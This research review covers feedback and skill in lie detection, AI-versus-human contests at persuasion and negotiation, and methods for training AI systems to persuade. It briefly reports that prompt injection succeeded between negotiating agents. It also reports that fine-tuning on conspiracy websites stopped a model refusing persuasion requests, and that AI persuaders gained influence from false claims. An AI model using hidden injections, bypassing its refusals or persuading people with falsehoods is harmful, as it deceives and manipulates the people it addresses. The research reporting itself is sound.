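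Some evidence supports training experienced officers. Matsumoto and colleagues (2012) taught police verbal and nonverbal cues that earlier research had supported. The officers then became more accurate on both lies and truths, so suspicion alone can't explain the gain. They improved on videos about mock crimes but not on videos of people stating opinions. A liar describing a crime has to invent or leave out events, whereas a liar stating an opinion may not have to. The researchers compared the officers' scores before and after training, so some of the gain could come from having taken the test before.

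### Practice with the right answers

Most lie-detection courses tell people which cues to look for. An alternative is to show people many statements, reveal which were lies and let them work out the cues themselves. *Producing deception detection expertise* (Blair, Levine and Vasquez, 2015) tested this with 19 graduate students over eight weeks. The students watched sets of interviews with people who denied or admitted cheating in an exam, judged whether each person was lying and then learned the truth. Their accuracy rose from about 69% on the first set to about 89% on the fifth.

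In the sixth set, people talked about a mock robbery, and the students' accuracy fell to 46%. The students had apparently learned how people answer questions about cheating in an exam, which didn't help them with the robbery. The experiment had no comparison group, so the later cheating interviews could also have been easier than the earlier ones. But it is a good example of what Hogarth and colleagues mean by a mismatch between the setting where people learn and the setting where they apply what they learned. The feedback within each set was immediate and correct, but the students could not have learned from it that their skill was so narrow.

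Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, found no benefit from a shorter course of feedback. They used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants each decide whether to split or steal a prize averaging more than £13,000. If both split, they share the prize. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The contestants talk before choosing, and almost all say they intend to split, but 46% steal.

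Viewers predicted the contestants' choices correctly 53.5% of the time. After every guess, some viewers learned what the contestant had done, but they were no more accurate over their 20 clips than viewers who didn't. Twenty clips are too few to learn much from. By the formula used earlier, if contestants with a certain habit stole 20 percentage points more often than the others, a viewer would need to see about 100 contestants with the habit and 100 without it to detect the difference reliably, even if she had decided in advance to look for it.

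A simple algorithm trained on 302 contestants correctly predicted the choices of 65.6% of another 128. It relied on facial expressions, voice and wording, but also on the contestant's age and the size of the prize. Older contestants, for example, stole less often. Such facts help predict who will steal but don't show how liars behave, so the algorithm's advantage doesn't come purely from reading people better. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy say the algorithm also used valid cues that viewers did not. At least for this show, that conflicts with Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that people rarely use the wrong cues. The 128 contestants came from the same programme as the 302 and faced the same choice, so it is unclear whether the cues would work elsewhere.

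The researchers then tested whether the algorithm could help viewers. They flagged four of 20 clips as showing someone very likely to steal or very likely to split, and three of the four flags were correct. Viewers who saw the flag before the clip became about five percentage points more accurate over all 20 clips. Their accuracy on contestants flagged as likely to steal rose from 41% to 61%. Viewers who saw the flag only after the clip relied mostly on their own impressions, and their overall accuracy did not improve reliably.

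Their impressions were too unreliable to justify that trust. In the earlier experiment, viewers thought they had got 56% of their guesses right, which was fairly realistic on average, but how well individual viewers thought they had done didn't correlate with how well they had actually done. People who can't tell their good judgements from their bad ones have trouble learning from them.

### What a confession teaches an interrogator

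Interrogators can work for years without getting a result that clearly shows they were wrong about a suspect. Confessions seem to give them better feedback than people watching videos get, but even a false confession appears to confirm the suspicion that led to it. A denial doesn't correct a mistaken suspicion, because guilty people deny things too.

Kassin and colleagues describe the rape of a jogger in New York's Central Park in 1989. Within 72 hours, five boys aged 14 to 16 had confessed in detail. They soon said that the police had coerced them, but juries convicted them on the strength of the confessions. Thirteen years later another man confessed, and his DNA matched the evidence from the scene. Until then, everyone involved in the questioning could count the case as a success. Trials often fail to correct such mistakes. In a study of 60 proven or probable false confessions, 73% of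 the defendants who went to trial were convicted.

In *He's Guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) showed 44 investigators from Florida and Ontario videos of suspects denying a crime, half of whom were guilty. The investigators were more confident than students but no more accurate. The results suggest that police training and experience make people more likely to say a suspect is lying, without making them better at telling who is.

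The officers' disbelief of denials looks more like a presumption of guilt than distrust of everyone, because investigators were also more likely than students to believe prisoners' false confessions. The investigators accepted 67% of the false confessions, compared with 46% for the students, and both groups accepted a little under two-thirds of the true ones. General distrust would have led the investigators to reject more of the confessions.

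That presumption may be sensible at work, where most confessions are probably true. Kassin and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with new participants and told them that exactly half the confessions were false. The investigators' bias disappeared, but they still got only 48.5% right, so removing the bias apparently didn't make them better at telling true confessions from false ones. They also remained more confident than the students. With only 20 investigators, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

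These comparisons can't fully separate the effects of police work from differences in who joins the police. An earlier experiment by Kassin and a colleague is more informative about training. They taught some people the Reid technique, a widely used commercial interrogation method, and those people were less accurate and more confident than untrained people.

### Questions that make liars contradict the evidence

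Almost all of these tests asked people to watch someone else's interview. Jarrett (2014), in *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*, reports the objection that real interrogators ask questions designed to get at the truth, rather than waiting for a suspect to give himself away. But Kassin and colleagues cite research in which people who questioned a speaker were no more accurate than people who only watched. If active questioning helps, the benefit must depend on what the questioner asks.

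One method, the strategic use of evidence, relies on a liar not knowing what the interviewer knows. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects*, give the example of a man killed in his villa after his birthday party. Police have found a guest's fingerprints on a wine glass. If they mention the glass first, a guilty guest can say he came to the party and left early, so they start by asking him to describe his evening. An innocent guest has little reason to hide the party, but a guilty one may leave it out. The police then reveal what they know in stages, perhaps first that they have information placing him in the city, then that it places him at the villa, and finally that his fingerprints were on the glass. A guest who has denied being there must then contradict either the evidence or his own earlier account.

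In the lens model, this method raises R_e. The interviewer asks questions that make the differences between liars and honest people larger, rather than becoming better at noticing faint differences. Hartwig and Bond recommended this kind of remedy.

Training in the strategic use of evidence worked well in an experiment by Hartwig and colleagues (2006) with 82 police trainees. Each trainee questioned one mock suspect, who was either lying or telling the truth. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them. The gain of 29 percentage points is far larger than the four or five points typical of lessons in spotting lies. The estimate is imprecise because each trainee made only one judgement, but even the low end of its 95% confidence interval is about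 11 points.

Li and colleagues tested whether practice adds anything to instruction. They assigned 78 people in China, none of them police, to receive no training, instruction in the method, or instruction followed by practice interviewing two AI suspects. After each interview, an experimenter told the trainee whether the suspect had lied and explained how to reveal the evidence better. Everyone then questioned a person playing a suspect.

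| Training | Correct judgements | Truthful suspects believed | Liars caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 26 | 3 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Instruction | 16 of 26 | 6 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Instruction and practice | 23 of 26 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Nearly all the improvement came from believing honest people more often, whereas ordinary lie-detection courses mostly make people call more statements lies. An interviewer who knows that liars are likely to contradict the evidence has a reason to believe someone who doesn't.

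The result for practice is less certain than the table suggests. The difference between practice and instruction alone just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the people who had practised did not reveal evidence more skilfully than those who had only read about the method. They may instead have become better at interpreting the answers. Both trained groups also had to pass the same test on the method before taking part, so they may have been more able or more motivated than the untrained group, but this can't explain the difference between the two trained groups.

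Experienced questioners have done even better. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert conducted 33 interviews and judged every one correctly. Five other experts were right in 97.8% of 89 interviews about cheating. When 136 students watched recordings of the first expert's interviews, they got 79.1% right, far above the 54% people usually score.

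The students had no special skill, so their success must have come largely from the answers that the expert's questions drew out. This is the best evidence that skill in lie detection depends more on obtaining information than on reading behaviour. The questions probably don't explain all of the expert's success, because he still scored about 20 points higher than the students. But he may have had information that they lacked, and the students' 54% comes from other studies with other liars. Some guilty people may have confessed under questioning, which would make those interviews easy for anyone to judge. Levine (2014), in *Active Deception Detection*, counts encouraging honest admissions as part of the method, along with checking facts and prompting cues. That is reasonable in everyday use, but it means that a score near 100% doesn't measure how well someone can spot a liar who keeps lying.

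Levine describes a harder test, a field experiment in which Ormerod and Dando gave airport security agents two weeks of training in either spotting suspicious behaviour or questioning passengers about the content of their stories. They then sent people with false stories through real airports. Agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, and agents who used questioning caught about two-thirds. These figures don't include the honest passengers the agents stopped, which matters a lot because almost everyone at an airport is honest.

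The advantage of questioning also depends on having something to check. In the experiments on strategic use of evidence, the researchers supplied the evidence, and Li and colleagues told their suspects not to stay silent. A real detective may have no such evidence, and a suspect may refuse to talk. Someone who lies about his feelings or intentions may say nothing that a record could contradict.

Checking facts, when possible, can also make practice more useful. An interviewer who looks up a suspect's train ticket learns whether that part of the story was true, without relying on a confession or his own impression. If he also checks the stories he believed, he gets the outcome feedback that most police work lacks.

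## Head-to-head tests of AI and people at persuasion and negotiation

Professional persuaders rarely learn how much each listener's opinion changed, so an AI system might beat them without having had much feedback either. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest contest between AI and skilled persuaders, which AI won. They gave some of the people measured feedback and made some of the AI systems write at human speed, so their results help explain why AI won.

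### Laypeople, canvassers and debaters

In three of the four experiments, each conversation was about one of ten positions on British policy, and listeners gave the before-and-after ratings described earlier. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were ordinary commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information. They moved opinions by about 12.9 points.

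| Human persuaders | Experience | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople chosen at random | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations (median) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.9 years of competition (average) | 8.3 | 4.6 |

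All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose which positions to argue, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI was still more persuasive than they were, and it beat the human persuaders on all ten issues. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

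The canvassers had held hundreds of times as many conversations as the tournament winners had in the tournament, but they were no more persuasive. This fits the career records described earlier, in which long experience without measured results often produced no visible gain. The comparison is imperfect because canvassers normally raise money by speaking to people, and arguing about policy in writing may use only some of the same skills.

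The tournament winners' advantage over random laypeople is also hard to interpret. The winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 contestants, who held 9,475 conversations, and they went on to move opinions by 2.5 points more than random laypeople did. But individual persuaders within each group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points after removing chance variation. If laypeople in general differ that little, picking the best tenth without error would raise the average by only about 1.2 points. The rest of the advantage may have come from higher pay, bonuses, four days' notice or practice. It probably didn't come from outcome feedback, because contestants learned only whether they had advanced.

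The highest estimate for any of the 275 people in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, about four points below AI's average there. Each person had only 8 to 25 conversations, so an exceptional persuader could be hard to spot, but the small spread between people makes it unlikely that there were many. As with therapists, a narrow spread doesn't mean that nobody could improve. AI's results show that a text conversation can move people further than any of these persuaders managed, at least if the persuader can write as fast as an AI.

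### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Either a canvasser or Claude talked by text with each participant, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who donated was six percentage points higher after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

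However, Claude had an advantage because it was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, a strategy that an earlier experiment had found effective at getting people to act. The canvassers had experience with the charity, but their firm would have needed controlled tests to know which of their methods caused people to give. The experiment also didn't include a slowed-down AI, so it can't show whether Claude's lead depended on writing more.

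### What coaching added

After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions, see what it would have said at any point, and reread their own conversations with a note of how much each listener's opinion had shifted. Until then, none of the human persuaders in the study had received feedback on their results. When the debaters argued the same issues again, their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

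AI's lead over them narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1, but about half of that came from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment. (The 6.0 compares the debaters only with AI in the same experiment, whereas the 4.6 in the table uses AI's average over three experiments.)

Each debater had about 20 scored conversations, too few to learn much by comparing results. By the formula given earlier, a debater who had tried two approaches ten times each could reliably detect a difference between them only if it was at least 26 points, twice the AI's entire effect. Even if all 43 debaters had pooled their records, they could have reliably detected only a difference of about four points or more. The small gain is therefore weak evidence about what people could achieve with plentiful feedback.

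The examples of what the AI would have said were probably more useful. Counsellors kept their skills after expert comments on only a few sessions, and the debaters also changed how they argued. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable claims, up from about three per conversation to four and a half. If extra claims helped the debaters as much as they seemed to help the AI, that increase would add about 1.6 points, which is well within the margin of error of their gain. They also spent 110 seconds on each message, up from 95. They may have learned what the AI did well but been unable to type fast enough to copy it.

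### Speed, length and the number of claims

Before coaching, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI replied with 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited some AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed. The limits made these AI persuaders 4.2 points less persuasive, and they tied with the coached debaters (difference of 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

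Because listeners were randomly assigned to the limited or the unlimited AI, the limits almost certainly caused the drop. The experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of speed, and some listeners may have disliked waiting a minute and a half for a reply. But the loss of information seems to have mattered more than the wait, because listeners' ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their enjoyment fell by about six.

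The limited AI also kept its conversations going longer than the coached debaters did, averaging 6.4 exchanges to their 4.7, so it wrote about 350 words per conversation to their 280. Per word, the debaters were at least as persuasive as the AI.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. The unlimited AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the limited AI about 12.

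The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues included the limited AI in their analysis, people were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims separately from everything else, so some of its apparent effect may come from detail or perceived expertise.

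Some of AI's speed advantage came from the rules of the contest. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text, and couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A real campaign could let its staff do both and give them an AI system to draft replies.

### Months later

In the follow-up survey mentioned earlier, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, though the smaller lead was statistically significant. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

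A single conversation with the best available persuader thus had only a small effect. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect or add to it, but this study didn't test them. The people being persuaded were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes exchanging messages with a stranger and risked at most £1. A doctor or a friend may have an advantage that no stranger can match, and a skilled negotiator or politician may do better in person. The results apply best to text conversations with people willing to read long replies.

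### Arguing for the right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz to test whether persuaders can make people believe something false, which changes in policy opinions don't show. The 1,242 American participants either answered ten two-option questions or tried to persuade those who did. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers could earn a bonus for accuracy, and human persuaders for success. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

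| How often quiz takers chose the persuader's answer | Claude | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| When the persuader argued for the correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Difference | 43 points | 50 points |

(Some questions were forecasts, for which the persuaders treated the recent trend as the correct answer.)

The last row comes closest to the measure of deceptive skill described at the start. Claude's listeners were worse than the human persuaders' listeners at telling good advice from bad. The raw figure of 45.7% overstates how well Claude deceives people, because people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Claude's wrong advice lowered accuracy by 15 points, compared with 8 points for the human persuaders' wrong advice.

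A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, gave a weaker result. The model beat the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers, by 6.5 points. The researchers also had to compare it with people from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning a new group.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, while the human persuaders' success stayed flat. The decline came from the questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. DeepSeek showed the same pattern. After quiz takers had stayed highly confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Some of that gap arises because people who know more answers are harder to mislead throughout, but there was no such gap with human persuaders.

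Quiz takers who already knew an answer could tell whether their adviser was misleading them, and some apparently used this to judge its other advice. This supports the earlier concern that listeners adapt, which here took less than half an hour. But Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, on questions where people could sometimes catch it. Listeners would have much less to learn from if a deceiver lied rarely, and only about things they couldn't check.

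Schoenegger and colleagues examined whether wording explained Claude's advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. It also used more words of complete certainty, such as "totally", and this was the feature most consistently linked to its advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for this did not reduce AI's lead. Confident wording may have helped Claude in the quiz, but it can't be the general reason why AI is persuasive. AI wrote more than people in both studies, although the separate effect of length in the quiz was too uncertain to establish.

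### Negotiating against people

Negotiation is a useful comparison because it has a clear score and because a long message full of facts doesn't make a bad price acceptable. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had MBA students negotiate by text with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. They measured how the two sides divided the "pie", the value a deal created beyond what both sides would get by walking away.

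In 68 negotiations where the only issue was the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the gains from the deal and the students took the rest. But GPT-5 was always the buyer. If the scenario favoured buyers, even slightly, some of GPT-5's advantage came from its role. Having some students play the buyer would have shown whether it did.

In the other contest, students and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with several issues to settle, and their roles were assigned at random. The students had just had a lesson on trading concessions across issues, the strategy the shop owner and the supplier needed in the earlier example. A program prompted GPT-5 to track what the other side seemed to want and to plan each round. The students took 53.8% of the pie and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in 40 negotiations. This was the fairer of the two tests, and it found no lead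 for AI. It had no group of untaught students, so it can't show whether the lesson helped.

People may also treat an AI opponent differently. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), participants in a Japanese laboratory bargained over 100 points with another person or a GPT-based agent. They offered more to people than to the AI, but were no more willing to accept unfair offers from people. An AI negotiator may therefore receive less generous opening offers, so its results could understate its skill. Fu and colleagues also describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people acting as retailers bargained with AI suppliers. The outcomes mostly resembled those between two people, and the AI suppliers did better only when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange offers but not messages.

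Other studies compare groups of people with groups of AI agents. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) had 216 people play a trading game, in which they achieved 59% of the surplus. AI agents based on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 62% from the same starting positions. The abstract of the paper's 2026 version adds that specialised statistical programs did better than both, by making aggressive offers that others often rejected. It was therefore possible to play better than either the people or the language models did, and a program could do so without being able to hold a conversation.

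Zhu and colleagues also used a different job negotiation to test how much value two negotiators could create together. On average, 23 pairs of students reached deals worth 87% of the maximum. Two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 80%. The planning program raised Claude's figure to 90% without further training or practice on people, much as a good lesson might improve a student's results. But copies of one model may interpret each other's messages more easily than two students do, so the 96% may not carry over to deals with people.

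### Negotiations between AI systems

More capable models usually get better deals from other AI systems. In an unusually realistic test, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold 69 employees' belongings without human approval of each deal. In two of the four versions of the market, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

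The employees did not seem to notice, and they rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Like the shop owner reading her contract, they did not see what a better negotiator would have obtained. If developers trained negotiating agents on their users' satisfaction, this feedback would barely distinguish a strong agent from a weak one.

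Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, also found that more capable models created more value, across nine models and 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. They compared the agents with the outcome that economic theory predicts for perfectly rational negotiators, not with people. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), however, concludes in its abstract that better models do not negotiate better. Its human negotiators settled at about $230,000, near the middle of the possible price range, while two of its four AI models drifted to $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. But all four were small GPT models, and the paper's conclusion is hard to defend given the results for larger and newer models in the other studies.

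AI agents still make expensive mistakes. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose user hoped to buy an iPhone for $500. The agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 and then bought the phone for $900, which was $400 more than the user had hoped to pay.

AI systems can also repeat negotiations with each other quickly, which provides the rapid practice that human negotiators lack. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote instructions for agents based on GPT-4o-mini and could test and revise them in a practice environment. The researchers then ran about 120,000 negotiations between the agents. They had calculated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were usually enough to identify the winner reliably, and a computer can run that many overnight.

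Some of the tactics that worked would be familiar to a human negotiator. Agents instructed to be warm reached more deals, though they took less of the value in those deals. But prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message so that the other AI obeys them, also worked, and it has no effect on a person. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also reports that models, especially small ones, can get low prices through odd moves that would probably fail against people. An agent that practised only on other AI systems could therefore become very good at beating them while learning little about people.

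Vaccaro and colleagues also tested their agents on people. When the paper appeared, 259 people had held 1,550 negotiations with the agents. The impressions agents left on people correlated moderately (0.54) with those they left on other AI systems. This is encouraging for developers who want to use AI opponents as stand-ins for people, but an agent can leave a good impression without getting a good price. The researchers were still collecting data because they needed at least 100 negotiations with people per agent to rank the agents reliably.

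### Where AI's lead comes from

The policy experiments allow a rough division of AI's lead over ordinary people. At the debaters' length and speed, AI moved opinions by about 9.7 points, compared with 4.7 for random laypeople. Writing more, faster, added another 4.2. So a little under half of the lead came from speed and length, and about five points came from something else. (Laypeople may also have written less than the debaters, in which case speed and length account for more.)

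Direct practice on people probably explains little of those five points. Hackenburg and colleagues used commercial models without training them to persuade. The models' developers may have trained them on customers' conversations, but as the account of post-training showed, ratings of answers are a poor substitute for measuring whether people changed their minds.

The AI did benefit from outcome feedback through its instructions. Researchers had learned from the 2025 experiments that providing information was the strategy that worked best on real people, so they prompted the AI to use it. The same advice would probably help human persuaders, since those who made more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, but typing speed limits how many facts a person can fit into a conversation. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or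 listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts.

Knowledge is the most likely source of most of the rest of AI's advantage. The limited AI matched debaters who had spent about 16 paid hours on research, and it could do this on any of the ten issues without preparing. AI's lead was also larger with listeners who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, versus 5.4 for those who knew more). But these experiments can't separate the effect of knowing more from that of choosing better arguments. A useful test would have an AI show debaters relevant facts during the conversation and let them paste in whatever they wanted. If they then caught up with the unlimited AI, its advantage would come from retrieving and writing information rather than from understanding listeners.

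The negotiation results also fit an explanation based on general ability. More capable models did better, and a planning aid helped a weaker one, even though none of the models had special practice on people. The AI had no clear lead when it couldn't win by writing more and its opponents had just learned the right strategy.

AI's speed advantage probably can't grow much further within one conversation. The unlimited AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical exchange. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a listener would need eight minutes of a 14-minute conversation to read them, plus time to think and reply. Adding more claims also has diminishing returns. Tripling the number from 12 to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points, so doubling it again would add perhaps 2.6 points if the trend continued. Further large gains would have to come from longer or repeated conversations, or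 from better choices about what to tell each listener.

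## Experiments that train AI systems to persuade

The AI systems that beat the debaters and canvassers had no special training in persuasion. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the most direct test of whether such training helps. The researchers measured how much tens of thousands of conversations had shifted people's opinions, trained AI systems on the results, and tested those systems on more people.

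The three experiments ran in Britain from December 2024 to May 2025, and in them 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. In total, 42,357 people took part, but the headline figure is 76,977 participants because it counts some of them more than once. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

### From opinion changes to a reward model

In the first experiment, people each talked to one of 13 models. Hackenburg and colleagues used the opinion changes measured in that experiment to train AI systems in two ways.

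One method was imitation. The researchers predicted each person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue and facts such as age and politics. After discarding conversations with the weakest models, they picked out the quarter in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train models to imitate 9,270 of these conversations.

The other used a reward model:

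1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations and cut each one off at every turn, so that a four-turn conversation provided four examples.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read each unfinished conversation and predict how persuasive it would prove by the end. To keep it from simply memorising the examples, they also had it predict other things, such as the person's next reply.
3. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at every turn.
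4. The reward model scored the replies, and the person saw only the one with the highest score.

This method chooses among the model's replies without changing the model, which limits its gains. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 replies scores about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and doubling that margin would take about 1,000 replies per turn. Reinforcement learning could produce larger gains because it changes the model itself.

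The table compares the gains from training with those from other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. Llama 3.1 is a family of models that Meta lets anyone download and modify. The large version took about 50 times as much computing power to build as the small one.

| Change | Persuasive effect without it (points) | Gain (points) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, small Llama | 5.9 | 3.0 | 51% |
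| Reward model, large Llama | 7.6 | 2.1 | 28% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Imitating successful conversations, both Llamas | 7.3 | 0.3 | 4% |
| Telling the model to use facts | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times as much computing to build the model | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Tailoring the conversation to the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

Only the gain from imitation could easily be due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the reward model raised the small Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it more persuasive than the large Llama was without a reward model. The small Llama seems to have gained more than the large one, but the difference is within the margin of error.

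Commercial models gained much less from the reward model. It made no difference to three of them in the second experiment (−0.1 points) and added 0.8 points to four in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which would give the reward model less variety to choose from.

Imitation probably failed because the outcome of a single conversation is weak evidence of the persuader's skill. The standard errors imply that final opinions varied by an SD of about 15 points after adjusting for starting opinions. If the conversations' real persuasive quality varied by an SD of 2 points, the most successful quarter would be only about 0.3 points better than average, because most of them succeeded by involving people who were easy to persuade. That is close to what imitation gained. A reward model can do better with the same data because it learns patterns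 across thousands of conversations.

It is less clear what patterns the reward model found. It led the Llama models to make 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation, and across the experiments each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The extra claims would therefore account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points the two models gained on average. The rest may have come from choosing more relevant claims or answering objections better.

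### What 56,283 conversations bought

Dividing the number of scored conversations by the gain gives about 24,000 conversations per point gained for the Llama models and 89,000 for the commercial ones. If listeners earned £12 an hour, as in the 2026 experiments, paying them for all the conversations would have cost about £100,000. That is about £160,000 per point for the commercial models, with a plausible range of £96,000 to £480,000.

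The Llama figure probably overstates the gain from training on the conversations, because the reward model was a version of GPT-4o, which was already a better persuader than either Llama. GPT-4o might have picked better replies for them without any training on opinion changes. Consistent with this, the reward model raised both Llamas to slightly above GPT-4o's own level of about 8.6 points but did little or nothing for GPT-4o. A comparison in which an untrained GPT-4o chose the replies would have shown how much the training contributed. Without one, the results for the commercial models are better evidence of what feedback adds to an already capable system.

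Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger gain through a much simpler analysis of the same conversations. They had randomly given the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values or provide facts. Each instruction was used in about 6,000 conversations in the first experiment, far more than they needed to see that facts worked best. The instruction to provide facts increased persuasion by 2.3 points more than a basic instruction to persuade, almost four times what the reward model added to commercial models. We would expect this if feedback quickly reveals the large differences between tactics, leaving only small ones to find.

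The experiment can't show how skill grows with feedback, because the researchers report results for a reward model trained on only one amount of data. Many curves pass through a single point. Take the average gain of 2.3 points for the Llamas, and suppose a developer collected ten times as many conversations:

- If the reward model had already learned all it could, the gain would stay at 2.3 points.
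- If the gain grows with the logarithm of the number of conversations, starting from zero at 1,000, it would reach about 3.6 points.
- If it grows with the square root of the number, it would reach about 7.3 points.

These forecasts have very different implications, and the data fit them all equally well. Someone with the transcripts could start to distinguish them without collecting more training data, by training reward models on a tenth, a quarter and half of the conversations. Detecting a difference of about a point would take about 3,000 new listeners per model.

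People may need much less feedback than AI systems to improve at persuasion. The debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues coached in 2026 gained 1.0 point after two sessions and about 20 scored conversations each, while the commercial models gained 0.6. The estimates are too imprecise to show which group gained more, and the debaters also saw what a better persuader would have written. But an AI system evidently needed a great deal of feedback for a gain of similar size.

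### A smaller test of outcome feedback

One experiment seems to reverse the result, with imitation helping and outcome feedback adding nothing. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained a small Llama model in three stages and tested its texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. The 835 American participants read texts from one of the stages, texts from GPT-4, or texts on neutral subjects.

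In the first stage, the model learned from conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to persuade. In the second, it learned to imitate written arguments, and its texts changed attitudes by 0.30 SD more than before. In the third, it learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' attitudes more than the other, but this added only 0.03 SD.

The second stage used arguments regardless of whether they had persuaded people, so its success isn't evidence about outcome feedback. It may have helped because the model had just been imitating conspiracy websites and needed examples of well-made arguments. Only the third stage used outcomes, and with about 167 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.3 SD or more. GPT-4's texts also did no better than the neutral ones, which is surprising given how well similar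 models have done elsewhere, so the experiment may have missed modest differences in persuasion.

### Larger models and newer ones

The figure of 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in computing comes from a trend across 17 models. The trend is clearest among models that Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same general chat training. Among models whose developers did the later training themselves, more computing made little visible difference (0.3 points per tenfold increase, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.9).

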